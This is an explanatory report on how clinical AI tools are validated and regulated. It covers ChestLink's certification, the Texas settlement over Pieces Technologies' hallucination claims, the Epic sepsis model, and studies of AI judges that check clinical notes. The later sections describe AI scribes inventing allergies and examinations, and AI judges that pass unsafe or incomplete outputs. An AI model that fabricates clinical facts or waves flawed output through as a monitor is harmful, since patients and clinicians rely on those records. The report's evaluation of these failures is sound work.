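Oxipit recommends that a new hospital introduce ChestLink in three stages. The hospital first runs the software on old X-rays to estimate how many it could release. ChestLink then drafts reports on live cases while hospital and Oxipit staff monitor them. In the third stage, it reports alone. Each site therefore gets its own external validation before the software works without a radiologist, though Oxipit takes part in judging its own product.

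In 2022 Oxipit expected the first clinical deployments of ChestLink in early 2023. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which has worked with the company since 2018, shows why progress has been slower. In the hospital's test on about 20,000 films, ChestLink could report 15 to 20 percent as normal with a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, according to an Oxipit case study. On a day with 80 to 100 films at three to four minutes each, that could save about 35 to 80 minutes of reading. But Leiden has not moved to fully autonomous reporting because it interprets Dutch and European law as requiring a physician to confirm a diagnosis before it goes out. The hospital is also modelling a slightly lower sensitivity, which would let ChestLink report more films on its own.

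Other hospitals also use such programs without making them fully autonomous. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) describe one that two English hospital trusts run as decision support. It labels the films with the lowest abnormality scores "High Confidence Normal" and shows the label to staff. Storey and colleagues suggest that hospitals could move such films to the back of the reading queue. If the program missed a tumour, a radiologist would still read the film, but later.

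The Swedish imaging company Sectra finished buying Oxipit in April 2026 and plans to seek approval for its products outside Europe. Sectra (2026) describes ChestLink as a leading example of autonomous AI but names no hospital where the software reports without a radiologist. Sectra's *Q&A* (2026) says that autonomous AI handles well-defined cases "when strict safety criteria are met" but does not give the criteria.

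If a hospital lets ChestLink report alone, errors among the released X-rays will be hard to find. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, so ChestLink would release around 4,000. At the Birmingham error rate, about six of those would contain a serious error. If radiologists reread a random 500, they would most likely find one or none. ChestLink's dashboard, like any tool's own log, wouldn't reveal the errors either. Hospitals would have to pool their samples or trace patients who later turned out to be ill. The UK's medicines and devices regulator has explored outside monitoring in AI Airlock, its test programme for medical AI. The pilot included a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors other companies' products after hospitals install them.

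### What a notified body examines

In the European Union, the maker of a device like ChestLink applies to a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has designated and supervises. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. No central agency authorizes such devices.

How closely the notified body examines a device depends on its class under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in class IIb. One could argue for class III, since a missed lung cancer can kill, although a single film is seldom the only chance to find it. The class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on whether a clinician reviews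 the result first, so a program that advises a radiologist and one that replaces the radiologist can be in the same class. According to Oxipit, the certificate covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". That wording doesn't refer to autonomy or to a restriction to normal films.

The maker must also submit a clinical evaluation. For diagnostic software, this must show that the output relates to a real clinical condition, that the software produces it reliably, and that it helps in the intended use. The evidence can come from published studies, the maker's own data or a new trial, though a class IIb program doesn't automatically need a trial. Oxipit had run ChestLink on more than 500,000 films at pilot sites and reported 99 percent sensitivity with no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark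 for autonomous imaging AI*. Even if only a fifth of those films were abnormal, 99 percent sensitivity would mean about 1,000 abnormal films labelled normal. The claim that none of these errors was clinically relevant therefore depends on who reviewed the films and how.

After certification, the maker has to keep collecting clinical data, and for class IIb devices it must update a safety report at least once a year. Mirto and colleagues point out that these duties are binding but the guidance on how to apply them to AI is not. For ChestLink, the most useful follow-up would be to reread released films regularly, but the regulation leaves the method to the maker's plan and the notified body's judgement.

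### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical devices that use AI and need a notified body's certificate count as high-risk, and ChestLink is one of them. Legislators postponed these duties in 2026, with the Council giving its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in products that other EU laws already regulate (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The August 2028 date applies to ChestLink because it is a regulated medical device, even though it is stand-alone software in the everyday sense.

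Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. For ChestLink, the delay is the most visible effect. A separate reform could change more. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation and moving devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Until Parliament and the Council agree to this, the existing device classes and the August 2028 date stand.

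Three of the postponed duties concern self-checks. Makers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level and the measures they used in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify which measures to use, so a maker could report the sensitivity for abnormal films and omit the passed-error rate.

Makers must also design the system so that people can oversee it, including by overriding its output or stopping it. In its account of Leiden, Oxipit cites the AI Act as one reason a physician must confirm each result. But certain biometric identification systems are the only ones whose results the Act requires people to verify before anyone acts on them, and its oversight duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. If Leiden needs a doctor's signature on every report, the reason is more likely to be Dutch medical law. A hospital could arguably provide oversight without reading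 every film, for example by letting the referring doctor request a radiologist's report, as Keski-Filppula and colleagues propose. That would help when a patient's symptoms don't fit a normal result, but it would do little for someone with an early tumour and no symptoms.

The third duty concerns changes. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the maker set out in advance and the notified body assessed at the start. US change plans are similar. This exemption might cover a threshold that adjusts itself to each hospital's films. In the second Danish study, lowering sensitivity from 99.9 to 99.0 percent doubled the number of films released but multiplied the number of abnormal films among them by about ten, so an assessor should ask for test results at both ends of any permitted range.

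### Independent review of evidence the public can't see

Supporters of the European system can fairly say that notified bodies see more than outside researchers. The Danish researchers had only the finished program and the X-rays, whereas a notified body can examine the maker's risk analysis, test records and complaints. It also audits the company regularly and can suspend a certificate.

But a notified body reviews tests that the maker designed and ran. It doesn't normally run the program on patients it has chosen itself, so its work is an independent review rather than an independent evaluation. For class IIb devices, it may examine the full technical file for only a sample of each group of similar products. It also depends on fees from the companies it certifies, although the state that designated it can withdraw the designation.

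The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The FDA's public decision summary for IDx-DR shows that ten people with retinopathy got no result. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so it requires no comparable document for ChestLink. A hospital has to ask the company which threshold the notified body accepted or how many released films experts reread. The Danish study provided some of this information, but it came a year after the certificate and included only 130 released films.

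Makers could publish the most important figures without revealing trade secrets. A hospital choosing such a program needs to know the approved threshold, how many of the released films were abnormal, and who judged them abnormal. It also needs the share of abnormal films in the test population to estimate the error rate for its own patients.

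## Pieces Technologies and Texas: advertised error rates for AI-written clinical summaries

Pieces Technologies is a Dallas company whose AI summarizes hospital patients' records. In November 2023, it advertised that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its summaries contained a "severe hallucination", meaning serious made-up content. The company based this figure on its own checking. Ten months later, it settled with the Texas attorney general, who had concluded that the figure was probably wrong.

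### From 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent

The software condenses as many as 6,000 pages of notes, laboratory results and vital signs into about 150 words and updates the summary every two minutes, according to D Magazine. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries for handovers, ward rounds and discharge planning. Clinicians read what Pieces writes, so it isn't strictly an autonomous tool. But a nurse starting a shift may read the summary instead of the record, in which case nobody compares the two.

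In a press release of August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) put its severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. By November the advertised rate was below 0.001 percent, a hundred times lower (*Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, 2023). The software may have improved that much in three months, and the chief executive had said in August that the rate was falling quickly. The November figure may also be a slip, because the August headline gave the rate as "<.001", which equals 0.1 percent, and someone could have added a percent sign to that number. Pieces published no data with either release to settle the question. It had produced two million summaries by November, so the first rate would allow up to 2,000 severe errors and the second up to 20.

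Pieces said it limited errors with human supervision and "adversarial" AI, in which one model challenges another's output. It guaranteed a low error rate in its contracts and audited the rate through its own program, SafeRead. It did not define "severe" in either release, say how many summaries clinicians had compared with the full record, or explain how it would count an error that SafeRead missed. If it counted only the errors its checks found, the advertised rate was too low. The guarantee has the same weakness, because a hospital can claim only for errors that somebody notices.

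A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions, which may be more common. In a hospital pilot, Stanford (2026) collected feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries and found omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent. One summary correctly reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was a preventive one for an unrelated condition. A physician rated this omission as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers saw no risk.

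### The settlement

The agreement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, became public on September 18, 2024. The state challenged Pieces' advertised "critical hallucination rate" and "severe hallucination rate", both below 0.001 percent (Goodwin, *Texas AG Enters Into Settlement With Provider of Gen AI Tools*, 2024). In a press release that day, the office of Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton (2024) called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals, but it did not give its own error rate. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

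According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must now clearly define any measure of its AI's performance that it advertises and disclose how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers how its products could cause harm and how to use them, so that hospital staff know how far to rely on them. These duties last five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end them after one year at the company's request.

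Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024)), but Pieces paid nothing. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in the press release, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

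Hospitals kept buying from Pieces after the settlement. The Ohio health system MetroHealth (2025) chose Pieces as its AI platform seven months later, and Smarter Technologies bought the company in September 2025. A hospital's confidence in a product isn't always independent evidence, since the hospital may also be an investor. Children's Health, a Dallas customer, had joined a $25 million investment in Pieces about a week before the settlement.

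### How many summaries someone would have to read

Independent clinicians would need to compare a random sample of about 300,000 released summaries with the full records, and find no severe hallucinations, to support the advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be about e^(−n/100,000), which falls to 5 percent when *n* reaches about 300,000. Each error the reviewers found would increase the sample size they needed.

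| Severe errors found | Sample needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" | Sample needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 775,000 |

Pieces could have tested its August claim in a few weeks with a modest team, but its November claim would have taken far more work to test. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to mark up one AI-written summary (Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*). At that speed, one person would need about 230 working years to mark up 300,000 summaries. At ten minutes each, which may be more realistic for 150 words, the work would still take 25 years.

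Many of the summaries also cover the same patients. Pieces wrote its first million for about 72,000 patients, roughly 14 each, and an invented diagnosis may persist from one update to the next. Reading all 14 summaries for one patient therefore yields much less information than reading 14 for different patients. If reviewers had read one summary for each of the 72,000 patients and found no severe errors, they could have supported a rate of about 1 in 24,000.

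A self-check doesn't reduce the work needed to prove a low error rate. Suppose the AI makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 drafts and the check catches 99 percent of them, so that about 1 in 100,000 released drafts has a severe error. To show that the check misses no more than 1 percent, the maker would need about 300 real errors, and the check would have to catch them all. To find that many errors without relying on the check, clinicians would have to read about 300,000 drafts, as many as they would need to test the released error rate directly.

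Published error rates suggest how good the check would have to be. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences and judged that 44 percent of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. If such errors occurred independently, about 6 percent of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. A check would have to catch more than 99.98 percent of the affected summaries to reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. Pieces may well have had a better model and a narrower definition of "severe", but tests of AI checkers on clinical notes have not found sensitivity close to that level.

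### Why the claim could escape device review

An FDA reviewer would have asked for the evidence behind such a figure, but Congress removed much clinical software from the agency's reach in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exclusion covers software that serves as an electronic patient record, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Another is the exemption for clinical decision support. It has four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out:

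1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on the software.

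A program that summarizes a patient's data for a doctor may meet all four conditions (JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*). Pieces can plausibly argue that its software does, though the first condition could be in doubt if the software interprets trends in vital signs from a monitor.

The exclusion's fourth condition is harder to meet in practice than on paper because it assumes that doctors will not rely mainly on the software. A doctor can always open the record behind a summary, but is unlikely to read 6,000 pages to check 150 words. The advertised error rate makes checking even less likely, since a doctor who believes that only 1 summary in 100,000 contains a serious fabrication has little reason to look at the record at all.

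### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly, treating software as a device if it gave a professional one specific answer instead of a list of options. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)). The agency rejected a formal petition against the guidance in January 2025, then conceded some of the same points a year later (Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*).

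In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6, the FDA said it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. It did not define "clinically appropriate" or say that such software falls outside the law. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that the agency has only chosen not to enforce the requirements and could change its mind.

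One of the FDA's examples resembles what Pieces does. Software may now turn a radiologist's findings into a draft summary that includes a specific diagnosis, if a professional reviews, revises and finalizes it (Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). The new policy changes little for software that only summarizes, which could already qualify, but it matters more when the software adds its own conclusion. The FDA also moved its warning about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, to the condition on independent review. Software for urgent decisions remains a device.

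Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, reply that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA authorization can now reach clinics without it. Their main concern is the handover from machine to clinician. They argue that letting a doctor trace the source of a recommendation doesn't show how much information the doctor needs or how best to present it. A summary may leave out what matters if it is too short, or bury it if it is too long. They also warn that agents working without review need to recognize their own limits, which AI does poorly, and that companies have little incentive to build more cautious systems unless regulators require it.

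Their second warning concerns tools that advise or treat patients directly, which remain devices under the new policy, as the training organization CITI Program also notes. The first applies to products like Pieces. The FDA recommends that makers show clinicians validation results and the software's known limits, but it doesn't review those results if the software is not a device. The day after it issued the new guidance, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*).

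### The Epic sepsis model

An earlier case shows how far a developer's own figures can differ from the results of an outside test. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, included in its software a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the program using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals came to use it without FDA review. Epic reported to its customers an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

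Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the program at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7 percent) involved sepsis. The program's scores from before the onset of sepsis gave an AUC of 0.63.

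At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the program flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The program missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 percent of the total. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the patients who stood to gain most from an alert.

Part of the gap came from timing. When the researchers included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then a doctor may have ordered antibiotics, and the program used such orders to predict sepsis. It could reach a higher AUC by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which is of little use to that doctor.

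Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the program as a hospital should before using it. That is a fair criticism of Michigan's results, but it also means that hospitals couldn't use Epic's own figures to predict how the program would perform before tuning. The program had been in commercial use for years before this one external validation exposed its weaknesses. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it. The company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the score less dependent on antibiotic orders.

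### A rule that asked who had tested the software

In January 2024 the federal office that certifies health-record software published a rule, HTI-1, that addressed this problem by requiring disclosure. From January 2025, companies such as Epic had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied with a certified system. Several concerned external validation: where the test took place, who ran it, how well the patients represented the population, and how the tool performed.

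The rule left two large gaps. It did not require any testing, because a company could state that information on external validation was not available. It also covered only tools that the record company supplied, so a hospital that bought a summary program directly from a firm like Pieces would generally not have received the same disclosures.

In December 2025 the office proposed removing these requirements in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. They remain in force unless a final rule removing them takes effect. Either way, hospitals can write the same questions into their purchasing contracts and refuse to accept "not available" as an answer about external validation.

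### What consumer-protection law can and cannot do

Texas could act against Pieces without a device classification or a new AI law because a ban on deceptive advertising applies to any product, including software that Congress has excluded from FDA oversight. Such a ban also lets a state challenge the error rate that hospitals see in a brochure.

Disproving a very low error rate also requires reviewing far fewer summaries than proving one. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 summaries would have only a 5 percent chance of containing at least one severe error. Finding two severe errors in 10,000 summaries would be very strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the figure Pieces gave in August 2023, reviewers would expect to find about five in the first 5,000. An attorney general with access to the records could commission such a review and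 publish the result, and hospitals would learn more from it than from the phrase "likely inaccurate."

Under advertising law, the state has to start an investigation, usually after hospitals have bought the product, whereas in device review the maker has to produce evidence before the first sale. Advertising law can come closer to device review than the Texas case suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. For a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000, a regulator could reasonably ask to see 300,000 reviewed summaries, or a convincing reason why fewer were enough.

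A company can disclose its method and still be using an unsound one. Pieces could comply by explaining that SafeRead had flagged very few severe errors, but a hospital would still have to recognize that this figure counts only the errors SafeRead caught. Consumer law also doesn't set a maximum error rate. A company can avoid scrutiny of its error rate by advertising no figure, or by calling its summaries "clinically reviewed" and leaving out how often the reviewers were wrong. The hospital would then know even less about the errors, and the state would have no number to challenge.

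## Experiments on AI judges: how often they miss clinical errors

Pieces described using one AI model to challenge another's output, and many developers now use an AI judge for the same purpose. In 2026, several research groups measured what such judges miss. The judges were much better at detecting false statements in clinical notes than omitted facts, and the number of errors they reported changed greatly with the wording of one instruction.

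Developers use AI judges mainly because clinicians can't review AI output fast enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), an article mostly by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, reports that one company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes an experiment by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge graded each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. At ten minutes each, reviewing a million notes a week would occupy more than 4,000 clinicians full time.

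### How a judge grades a note or an agent's actions

A scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Before an AI judge scores these notes, clinicians write criteria for a good one, for example that it records every allergy the patient mentioned. The developer puts these criteria into the judge's prompt, along with the transcript, the draft note and often a few examples that people have already scored. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, the prompt contained the full criteria, four scored examples and an instruction not to let an answer's length or phrasing affect the score. Each judge returned scores on 11 dimensions with a brief justification.

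The system then acts on the score by comparing it with a threshold. For example, it might release any note that scores at least 8 out of 10 and send the rest to a clinician. Some judges instead rate a note pass or fail, or pick the better of two drafts.

A judge grading an agent may need more than the final answer, because an agent can reach a correct answer through unsafe steps. The heart-failure agent might propose a suitable dose of spironolactone without looking up the patient's potassium. A judge given only the dose would pass it, but one also given the record of the agent's actions could notice the missing step.

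### High agreement can hide missed errors

Studies of AI judges often report how frequently the judges agree with clinicians. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge evaluating answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians 93.1 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.852, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a good result, but agreement rates don't show how many errors the judge missed.

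Abou Mrad and colleagues demonstrate this with invented sets of 100 notes. Clinicians and an AI judge each decide whether a note is safe, meaning it keeps an instruction to seek emergency care. The table reconstructs their example, with passed-error rates and kappas calculated from the counts.

| Judge | Unsafe notes | Caught | False alarms | Agreement | Sensitivity | Passed-error rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
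| Unsafe notes common | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 90% | 10.0% (5/50) | 0.80 |
| Unsafe notes rare | 5 | 0 | 5 | 90% | 0% | 5.3% (5/95) | −0.05 |
| Judge A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 5.0% (5/100) | 0 |
| Judge B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 100% | 0% (0/90) | 0.64 |

In the first two rows, the judge passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones, so it disagrees with the clinicians on ten of 100 notes. Agreement is 90 percent whether 50 notes are unsafe and the judge catches 45 of them, or only five are unsafe and it misses them all. The judge in the second row is worse than no check, because it removes five safe notes and leaves every unsafe one, which raises the error rate among released notes from 5 to 5.3 percent. Judge A passes everything and has the same agreement as judge B, which catches every unsafe note. A tool good enough to sell should produce few unsafe notes, so the rows with five unsafe notes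 are more realistic.

In a 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* paper, summarized by Abou Mrad and colleagues, Gershon and colleagues tested AI judges on answers from a pediatric decision-support system. The judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when prompted to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a sensitivity of at most 11 percent. A maker could publish the agreement on the graded scale, then use the same judge with a pass-or-fail prompt to block unsafe answers, which would give patients almost no protection. An earlier poster by Gershon's group, *LLMs as Medical Evaluators Show Correlation With Pediatricians*, compared four OpenAI models with three pediatricians on 51 answers. The average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, so agreement on a scale also depended heavily on the model.

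Judges and clinicians may also disagree about which of two texts is better. Pakull and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared AI judges with panels of experts. For each type of task, they took a judge that matched the experts well and worked out what would have changed if it had replaced the panel. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the winner changed in 41.7 percent of comparisons when the task was to choose between two texts. A judge may therefore be unreliable for deciding which version of a tool is better.

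A judge can also reach the clinicians' verdict for the wrong reason. In DeLucia and colleagues' study of answers to patients, judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely identified the same missing information. An agreement score would count these cases as successes, but if the judge had sent the answers back for revision, it would usually have requested the wrong addition.

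### Facts missing from the note

Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in three published human audits of AI-written notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can detect omissions. The researchers work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they released their test set, prompts and judgments.

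The researchers first needed notes with a known error. They examined 98 clinician-written notes from public collections, but every one differed from its transcript in at least one important way, so the notes could not serve as an answer key. They then extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made copies with a single change each. The main test used 112 complete notes, 293 copies with a fact removed, and 202 with something added or altered. The consultations involved actors or invented patients.

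The eight judge designs all used the same underlying model and covered every combination of three choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Judges gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and they graded each note either once or eight times with the results combined.

The researchers first measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the complete note. A tie counted as half a correct answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. The eight judge designs scored 79 to 94 percent on added or altered facts and 50 to 63 percent on omissions. Even when the missing fact was critical to the patient's care, the best design scored only 68 percent.

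In practice a judge has no complete copy to compare against, and the judges did worse on single notes. One yes-or-no design flagged 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32 percent of the complete ones. The best scoring design flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The judge can compare an invented diagnosis with the transcript, but if the note leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, it contains no words to compare. Rewording the prompt, taking eight votes and using software to optimize the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector for omissions, at least with the small amount of computation the researchers allowed each judge.

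A judge from Google's Gemini family had the same weakness, though one of its two designs flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions and no more than 4 percent of complete notes. A maker therefore can't apply a sensitivity published for one model to another.

### Checking one fact at a time

Detection improved when the researchers broke the search for omissions into specific questions. In their pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. A judge then marks whether each fact is in the note. If any critical fact is missing, the pipeline flags the note and names the fact. A cheaper method uses a single prompt that tells one model to list the facts and check them, with enough computing time to do both.

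| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring design of the eight | 8.3% | 6.5% | not compared here |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |

Sensitivity for critical omissions was 40 percent with the pipeline and 59 percent with the single prompt. These are improvements, but most omissions still get through. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 notes omit an important fact, close to the rate the same team found in commercial products. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would release 9,401 notes, 1,131 of them with an omission. The passed-error rate would fall from 15 percent without a check to 12 percent with the pipeline and about 10.6 percent with the single prompt.

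Both methods had particular trouble when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who looks for an examination finding under "examination" may miss it if it appears only in the closing assessment, even though the note arguably omits nothing.

The pipeline's score was also relatively poor at detecting invented or altered facts, since adding a false statement doesn't remove a true one. A maker that adopted it would need a second judge to catch those errors.

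The thresholds did not carry over to real products. When Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52 percent of the notes with a known omission and 22 percent of those with no known error. The single prompt flagged 85 percent and 44 percent, respectively. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because real notes often leave out several facts and an earlier review had removed only confirmed errors. Resetting the single prompt's threshold on these notes lowered false alarms to 5 percent but also lowered sensitivity to 32 percent. A hospital would have to repeat that adjustment with its own notes before relying on the judge.

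The main weakness of the evidence is that no outside clinicians labelled the omissions in the test set. A concise note can properly leave out some of what a patient said, so some of the omissions the judges missed may be facts a clinician would also have left out. This objection applies less to critical omissions, and the judges did poorly on those too.

### One instruction and two error rates

Even when a judge has a specific error to consider, its verdict depends on how strict its instruction is. The same team showed this in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI judges then confirmed or rejected the 5,898 that the model had rated as reasonably important.

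The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3 percent of the notes. In some telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded a physical examination that could not have happened. In another case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. The invented allergy could have kept a doctor from giving aspirin for a heart attack.

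To measure the effect of the instruction, the researchers had the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, under two different instructions, with the same evidence and settings. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

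| Judge and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Panel of both with a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A company that sells a scribe could therefore report that 28 percent or 97 percent of the same notes contained an error, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the strict instruction. A regulator or hospital can't compare two products, or even two versions of one product, unless it sees the instruction along with the error rate.

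Fox and colleagues don't claim that either rate is the true one. Two clinicians, one of them an author, accepted 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they reviewed. But they also accepted all 13 rejected errors mixed in, which suggests that the strict standard leaves out real problems. Since they accepted all but one of the 46 items, they may also have been inclined to accept anything flagged as an error.

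### A safety gain that halved with a different judge

The choice of judge can also change how much a safety measure appears to help. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop AI models from giving a firm diagnosis or treatment plan on too little information. In the prompt, Afrasyab instructed the models to list the evidence they had and lacked, decide whether they had enough, and avoid a definite answer if they didn't. Four models each answered 300 cases twice, once with this prompt and once with an ordinary one.

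In the grades from the main judge, a small OpenAI model, the share of unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 49.3 to 24.7 percent. When Afrasyab had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 grade the same answers, the share fell by 13.1 percentage points, about half as much. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges graded, the main judge rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

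Physicians who didn't know the judges' verdicts then reviewed a sample of the answers. Where the judges disagreed, the physicians agreed with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could assess. This result comes from only two reviewers, because Afrasyab excluded a third who had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. In a separate sample with more unsafe answers, the main judge caught all six that most of the physicians called unsafe, but it also flagged 45 percent of the safe ones. Because there were only six such unsafe answers, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 61 percent.

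This judge raised too many alarms and the pediatric judges too few, and either error could mislead a regulator who saw only the headline figure. The improvement was probably real, since both judges found one. Afrasyab also ruled out that the main judge was favoring answers just for using the prompt's headings. When a different prompt kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the judge rated 80 percent of the answers unsafe, compared with 23 percent under the cautious prompt.

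### Why a panel may miss the same errors

A developer could use several judges to reduce these problems, but this helps only if the judges tend to miss different errors. If three judges each catch 80 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote would catch about 90 percent. If all three miss the same errors, the vote would still catch only 80 percent.

Majority voting can make detection worse when each judge is weak. If three judges each catch 40 percent of errors independently, at least two of them will flag an error only 35 percent of the time. The developer could instead hold back an output whenever any judge objects, which would catch 78 percent of errors. But if each judge had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the panel would also hold back about 14 percent of correct outputs.

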